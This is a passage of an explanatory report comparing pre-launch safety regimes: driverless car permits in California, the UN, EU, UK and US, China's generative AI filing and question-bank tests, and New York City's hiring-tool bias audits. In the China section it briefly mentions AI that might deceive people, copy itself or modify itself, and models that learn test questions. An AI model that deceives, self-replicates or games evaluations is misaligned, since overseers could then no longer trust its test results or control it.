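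The DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence, so it may not see all the data, though it can ask for more and consult outside experts. The rules set no numerical limit for "unreasonable" risk. Officials must therefore judge whether the evidence on a hazard such as roadworks is sufficient, and two officials could reasonably disagree. A numerical limit would make decisions more consistent, but a company could not show before launch that its cars met a strict one.

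### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Let *p* be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a company must drive far enough that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

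*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the US death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That assumes no deaths. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two deaths about 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths at the human rate.

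California's 50,000 miles are far too few to establish even a car's rate of injury crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones. Waymo's published figures imply that human drivers in comparable conditions have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same rate would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one, and a car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record over 50,000 miles shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

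The mileage requirement makes more sense as a way to limit harm while the company and the DMV look for serious faults. If a system were ten times as deadly as the average human driver, 50,000 miles of testing would have about a 1 in 180 chance of killing someone. Over 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026, the same system would kill about 30 people. Hard braking and system failures happen far more often than deaths, so they can expose a bad system early.

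Simulation can test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. A company can run the case of a child stepping out from behind a parked van 10,000 times, at different speeds and in different light. But the results depend on how closely the simulated child, van and camera match real ones, and nobody can simulate a situation they have not thought of. Regulators therefore ask for an argument that combines evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests.

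Despite the limits of this arithmetic, companies should provide strong evidence where feasible. A company can arrange 3,000 encounters with road closures on a track or in simulation. If its car enters none of them, the company can be 95% confident that the car would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures of the kinds tested. A regulator could therefore set numerical limits for many specific tasks, even though it cannot demand proof of a low death rate before launch.

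### Type approval under UN and EU rules

Most countries outside North America use type approval for cars. A public authority examines a design before sale, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle that matches it. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems.

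The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

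Assessors first audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which must cover development, production and use (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and presents its safety case. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

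The draft required the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". That is stricter than requiring it to match the average for all drivers, which includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes the lack of a single performance threshold. This flexibility lets one set of rules cover both a slow shuttle and a motorway truck, but two national authorities could judge similar evidence differently, and under mutual recognition a lenient approval in one country would count in the others. The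 international motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the agreement behind it, a new regulation takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. It can therefore take effect in late December 2026 at the earliest. Countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation must consider adopting it into their own law, but they do not have to adopt it.

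The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses the safety concept, checks whether simulations match reality and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must keep reporting on safety once the vehicles are in use. The original regulation allowed only small series, which for cars meant up to 1,500 of one type a year. Approval covers the vehicle, while member states still control where and how driverless services operate. These rules matter more to carmakers than the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements apply to cars only indirectly.

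### Authorisation in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step separate from type approval. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

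The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives after launch. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If no such person is needed, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

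Most of this system depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, so Britain will have some experience with paying passengers before authorising vehicles under the full system.

### Self-certification under US federal law

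The US federal government does not require a driverless car's driving ability to be certified before launch. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale, and no federal standard sets how well driving software must drive. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and other ordinary equipment can meet all the federal standards even if its software runs red lights.

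NHTSA acts mainly after launch. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. California's permits partly make up for the lack of a federal approval requirement before launch, but they also depend on federal information. Companies must send the DMV their federal crash reports, as well as copies of any defect reports on the day they file those with NHTSA. If NHTSA withdraws its crash reporting order, companies testing in California must continue to report crashes to the DMV under the order's June 2025 version.

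Federal standards can also block a vehicle for reasons unrelated to how it drives. According to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision for the CPUC, robotaxis built by Amazon's Zoox have no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. A vehicle with such a design may need a federal exemption before California will approve it.

The systems differ most in who has to be convinced before launch:

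| System | Who decides | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV and, for passenger services, CPUC | Test miles, safety case and company certifications | In force, with some of the 2026 rules phased in |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Audit, safety case and three kinds of tests | Adopted but not in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Audit, safety concept and tests | In force since 2022 |
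| Britain's 2024 Act | Transport secretary | Type approval and proof of safe, legal self-driving | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| US federal standards | Manufacturer | Its own certification of the vehicle's equipment | In force |

### Cruise loses its permits

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

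On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its system had not detected that she was underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed DMV officials a video that ended before the car began to drag the woman. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, at times over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

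The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, but the company stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A permit system that relies on companies to report their own accidents needs a way to check those reports. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can demand video and sensor data about a collision, and cars must store at least the 30 seconds of data before it. Those 30 seconds would not have been enough in the Cruise accident, where the dispute was about what happened after the impact. The DMV can ask for other data, but the car may not have stored them.

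### Waymo's ban from freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated problems with construction zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

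The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, six days after the incident on Route 101. The ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so the company cannot continue on freeways by calling the trips tests. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did here (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the agency waits to finish its investigation.

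Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars did not collide with anything, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The DMV therefore acted on a risk, without waiting for harm. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, providers generally do not have to report a near miss as a serious incident.

Waymo has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force meanwhile. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo has corrected the problems. Waymo must send the DMV data on how it has done so. The rules set no minimum number of construction zones that its cars must pass through safely before the ban ends.

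Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County as the places where Waymo's cars had used freeways. The wider pause made sense if the fault lay in software that all the cars shared. But it protected passengers in Texas only because Waymo chose to include them. It was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had paused freeway rides because of safety problems.

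The company's cars continued to operate on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. Cruise, by contrast, lost all its driverless service in California. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the DMV to limit a fleet's size, area, hours or roads, or to require a safety driver. An agency may be quicker to impose a narrow ban than to shut down a service that many people use. But it might choose a narrow ban even when the underlying fault also affects other roads, since city streets have construction zones too.

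Waymo also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Companies usually fix recalled driving software with an update, which they can install without taking the car to a garage. Until an update is ready, the cars may stay on the road with a known fault. California's rules allow but do not require the DMV to immediately suspend the affected vehicles if an open recall concerns the driving system.

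California also monitors driverless cars in less drastic ways. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. From 2028, local authorities can also impose penalties of up to $10,000 if a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports.

The DMV has also changed which problems companies must report. It used to collect annual counts of "disengagements", the times when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. A company could lower its count by telling drivers to intervene less. The new rules require monthly reports of system failures that made the driver take over, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a draft under which companies with deployment permits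 would report quarterly.

### What Waymo's crash data can show

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, and if the human figure is right, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

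The main uncertainty is therefore the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo's researchers explained their method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They counted the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

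Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers corrected for this using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, leaving it out would lower the 82% to about 74%, so most of the difference would remain.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's own percentage, which covers only crashes with injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that data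 on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Even so, the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the roads they have mostly used.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. There have also been deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that counts all crashes has to include such cases. With so few deaths, a difference of one or two would change the result considerably.

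The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. If a new version were twice as dangerous as the last, a few million miles with it would barely change the combined figures. To decide on the next update, the DMV would need figures for the version now on the road, which take months to accumulate.

Waymo's cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes on average and still be unsafe on freeways, for example around construction. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles probably come from slower roads. The incidents behind the California ban caused no injuries, so the crash figures don't include them.

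## Generative AI services in China: security assessment and filing before public release

In China, a company that wants to open a chatbot or image generator to the public must first assess the system's safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Chinese standard sets pass marks. For example, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The EU AI Act and California's driverless car rules instead leave the acceptable level of risk to someone's judgement.

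### Which services need a filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public. A hospital could therefore let its staff summarise records with a language model without filing anything, but it would have to file before offering the same model to the public as a health adviser.

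Article 17 limits the assessment and filing to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials apply the requirement to nearly all generative AI open to the public, and perhaps to some products for businesses.

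Generative AI services in China need two separate filings (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The algorithm filing, which dates from 2022, is due within ten working days after launch. Lawyers told Bit Wise that it is largely a formality. The generative AI service filing is much more demanding because officials test the service themselves.

An app that directly uses a model someone else has already filed needs only a registration.

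| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A video app's recommendation system | A company's own chatbot | A travel app that calls a filed chatbot |
| Main documents | Description of the algorithm and a self-assessment | Safety assessment report, data annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions | Much the same, but no safety assessment report |
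| Who handles it | The national CAC | The provincial CAC, then the national CAC | The local CAC |

### From self-assessment to national review

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the procedure. For a Guangzhou company that has trained its own chatbot, it works like this:

1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial CAC.
2. It assesses the chatbot, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
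3. The provincial CAC reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model and submits them again.
4. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review.
5. If the chatbot passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start the filing again.

The company must supply test accounts both with and without its additional content filters, so officials can see what the model itself produces. This matters because users often find ways around filters.

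*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, allows a company to do the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If the company does its own, the report must be signed by its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment.

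The CAC does not publish what its officials test. Bit Wise's sources agreed that the officials care most about content, and some said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing. A company may have to retrain its model several times before the CAC is satisfied.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators created something like a licence by not accepting filings until they were satisfied. Article 17 of the law gives Zhang some support because it refers to the 2022 rules, which let companies file after launch. But the Guangzhou guide describes two reviews that a company can fail, so Sheehan's account better fits the filing of a new chatbot. Zhang's account fits the registration of an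 app built on a model that has already been filed.

### What the standard tests

The current tests come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed the 2024 document from TC260 and kept most of that document's figures. The "GB/T" prefix marks the standard as recommended, but it is meant to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it risks having its filing rejected. The organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so the industry helped write the tests it must pass, though no single developer set them.

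It lists 31 risks in five groups. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
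| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and update the question banks at least once a month. The assessment then takes samples from the training data and the question banks:

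| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, with keywords and classifiers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
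| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company must also sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items passes if no more than 160 are unacceptable.

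The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese history would fail, so its developer has to train it to give answers that the authorities accept. Only specialised models, such as a tax adviser, may leave out topics outside their field, and they must refuse questions on those topics.

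### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 show

Suppose the Guangzhou company draws 1,000 questions at random and its chatbot answers 900 acceptably. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.019,

or 88.1% to 91.9%. The chatbot passes, because the standard looks only at the score and not at the margin of error. A model with a true rate of 89% would have about a one in six chance of doing as well. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the chatbot would need about 916 acceptable answers.

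This true rate applies to questions like those in the company's own bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the margin for the whole bank shrinks to about 1.3 points. But a larger sample doesn't help if the questions are too easy. The state sets the pass mark, as Levy and Perl want for high-risk systems in Europe, but the company writes the questions and the procedure for judging the answers.

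The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but does not require the company to keep those questions out of the test. A model that has learned the test questions may do much worse when a user words them differently. The officials' own tests could reveal this weakness, but outsiders cannot check whether those tests do.

The score also doesn't show which questions the chatbot failed. If the bank of 2,000 has only 20 questions on each of the 14 risks in the last three groups, such as privacy, the sample will include about ten on each. The chatbot could fail every question on ten of these risks and still score 900 if it made no other mistakes. A perfect result on one risk is also weak evidence. If the chatbot passes all 25 sampled questions on terrorism, its failure rate on that topic could still be as high as about 12%, by the 3/*n* rule from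 the driverless car calculations.

A score of 900 out of 1,000 does not mean that one in ten ordinary users will get an unacceptable answer, because the questions deliberately cover risky subjects, while most people ask about homework or recipes. The score also applies to the model's output before any filtering, so the service that users see may do better.

### Filings, waiting times and penalties

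By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services was 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 at the end of 2024 (Cui, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The administration added 133 filed services in September and October 2026.

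These figures do not show how long each company waited, and neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a deadline for the decision. Apple's AI features for the iPhone won approval in July 2026, nearly 21 months after their US launch, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). Apple reportedly also needed Chinese partners, Baidu and Alibaba, so the review may account for only part of the delay.

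The number of refusals is unknown because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can keep adjusting the model and trying again, but some may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed filing. The other 55% did not all fail, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

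There is more evidence of enforcement against products already available. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps in July 2023 that offered ChatGPT services without the necessary permits. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. It is unclear how many of these products had skipped the filing and how many had broken other rules.

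Penalties come mainly from China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

### Duties after launch

The provider is legally responsible for what its service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and distributing it, correct the model through retraining or similar measures, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records and report the violations. If officials inspect the provider, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

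The standard also requires the company to monitor what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and handle complaints within time limits it sets itself. The company should update its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose the number but requires it to announce its rule.

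Under China's Interim Measures, the duty to report depends on whether content is illegal, while the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine and the user ends up in hospital, the provider may have to correct the model, but the Interim Measures do not clearly require a report because the answer may not count as illegal content. If the chatbot insults a national hero, the provider probably has to report it even if nobody was hurt.

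After an important update, the company must repeat its own safety assessment. The Chinese standard does not explain what makes an update important, whereas the EU and the FDA at least try to define which changes need a new assessment. The law also requires the company to file certain changes, but the CAC recorded a change to only one filed service in September and October 2026. Companies surely updated far more models, so in most cases probably only the company checked the new version.

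Several newer rules extend these duties. Providers must now label synthetic content and show the name and filing number of the model they use, according to a Beijing notice relayed by 智通財經 (2025). Measures on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions, came into force in July 2026. The standard also covers models that run on a phone, which must have their own keyword filter and security logs. A phone that stays offline does not receive filter updates, so an old version of the model can remain in use long after the company has corrected a fault. Ten such phone services completed filing between July and October 2026, according to the CAC and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

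### Can a binding test coexist with fast deployment?

The growth in filings is good evidence that companies can still launch AI products when a test is compulsory before release. In December 2025, 602 million people in China were using generative AI, up 141.7% in a year (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). The system can cope partly because many apps rely on the same filed models. Of the 2,200 services and applications on the CAC's lists, 43% needed only a registration.

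But nobody knows how many products would have appeared without the test, or how much sooner. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) notes that China also blocks Western chatbots. A Chinese company waiting for approval therefore does not lose customers to an American rival that launched without it. The same delay might hurt a country with an open market more. According to Semafor, some Chinese officials also worry that too much regulation would hold the country back.

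Fast growth could also mean that the test is not very strict. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the rapid development of new models in China. Specialised agencies now help companies pass, according to a Wall Street Journal headline quoted in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. Their help may improve test results without making the models safer.

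### What the regime protects

Critics see the assessment mainly as a tool of political control. The Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* describes an ideological test that chatbots must pass before they go public. The standard gives this view some support, because the questions a model should refuse need only cover the first two groups of risks, and those groups get more test questions per risk than the others.

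The political content of the assessment also seems to affect chatbots' answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same questions in Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, with the accounts set to New York. When asked about one-party rule or the country's leaders, all three repeated the government's position. This does not show that the filing caused the answers, since China's wider censorship laws would push developers in the same direction.

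The test covers more than ideology. Only 400 of the 2,000 questions have to concern "core socialist values", a category that also includes terrorism and obscenity, which many other countries regulate. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and dangerous medical errors, although a chatbot could do badly on several of these and still pass.

The larger omission is dangerous capabilities, as opposed to offensive or illegal text. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. Instructions for making a weapon might still fail the assessment as terrorist or otherwise illegal content, but companies do not have to include any test questions about them.

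Adding such questions would be easy, but a thousand short answers would be weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network over several days. Testing for that requires experts, tools and a secure environment. A World Internet Conference report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law contributed to both that report and the 2025 standard, as did several people from Chinese AI companies, so some of the people who wrote China's current test probably know what it leaves out.

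## Two launch gates that failed: hiring audits in New York City and the Boeing 737 MAX

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them. Few employers have published an audit, and even a very bad result does not oblige an employer to stop using the tool. The US approval process for airliners is far stricter, but the Boeing 737 MAX passed it in 2017. Two of these aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both cases, many of the assessors were paid by a company that wanted to use or sell the product.

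### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to screen applicants for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer must do three things before using such a tool:

- obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor, and a new one every year;
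- publish a summary of the results and the date on which it began using the tool;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability. The employer is responsible for the audit, so a vendor may sell a tool that nobody has audited.

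Fines start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026) and can reach $1,500 per violation per day (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could therefore owe almost $150,000.

*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes the bias audit as a novel concept that was still undefined when the city passed the law. DCWP had to define it, and published two drafts and held two public hearings before adopting the final rule (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023).

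### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a retailer's tool screens 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 250 | 120 | 48% | 0.96 |
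| Hispanic | 150 | 63 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |

The auditor must make the same calculation for men and women, and for combinations of race and sex such as Black women, but may leave out any group under 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability.

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The retailer's tool has a ratio of 0.76 for Black applicants. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer can publish that result and keep using the tool. It may still face a claim under anti-discrimination law, and the claimant could use the audit as evidence.

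A fixed pass mark would reject some fair tools by chance, which is a reasonable argument against having one. If only 20 of the applicants were Black, selecting eight of them would give a ratio of 0.80, while selecting seven would give 0.70. The city could instead have required employers to investigate or explain a low ratio, but as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law imposes no duties at all when an audit finds a disparity.

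For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in each group's chance of an interview. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

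### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits in 44 reports, which were all the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios concerned race, or race and sex combined. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the legally required date of first use in 86% of the audits. For the 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the public record does not show which.

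The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an applicant often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that published it. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

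Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

If another 100 people had applied to the retailer without stating their race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 76/300 to 176/300. Dividing by the 50% rate for white applicants gives a ratio between 0.51 and 1.17. By the same method, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants. These are extreme cases, in which all the missing applicants belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others,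 the share fell to 28%. DCWP does not let employers estimate the race of applicants who did not state it.

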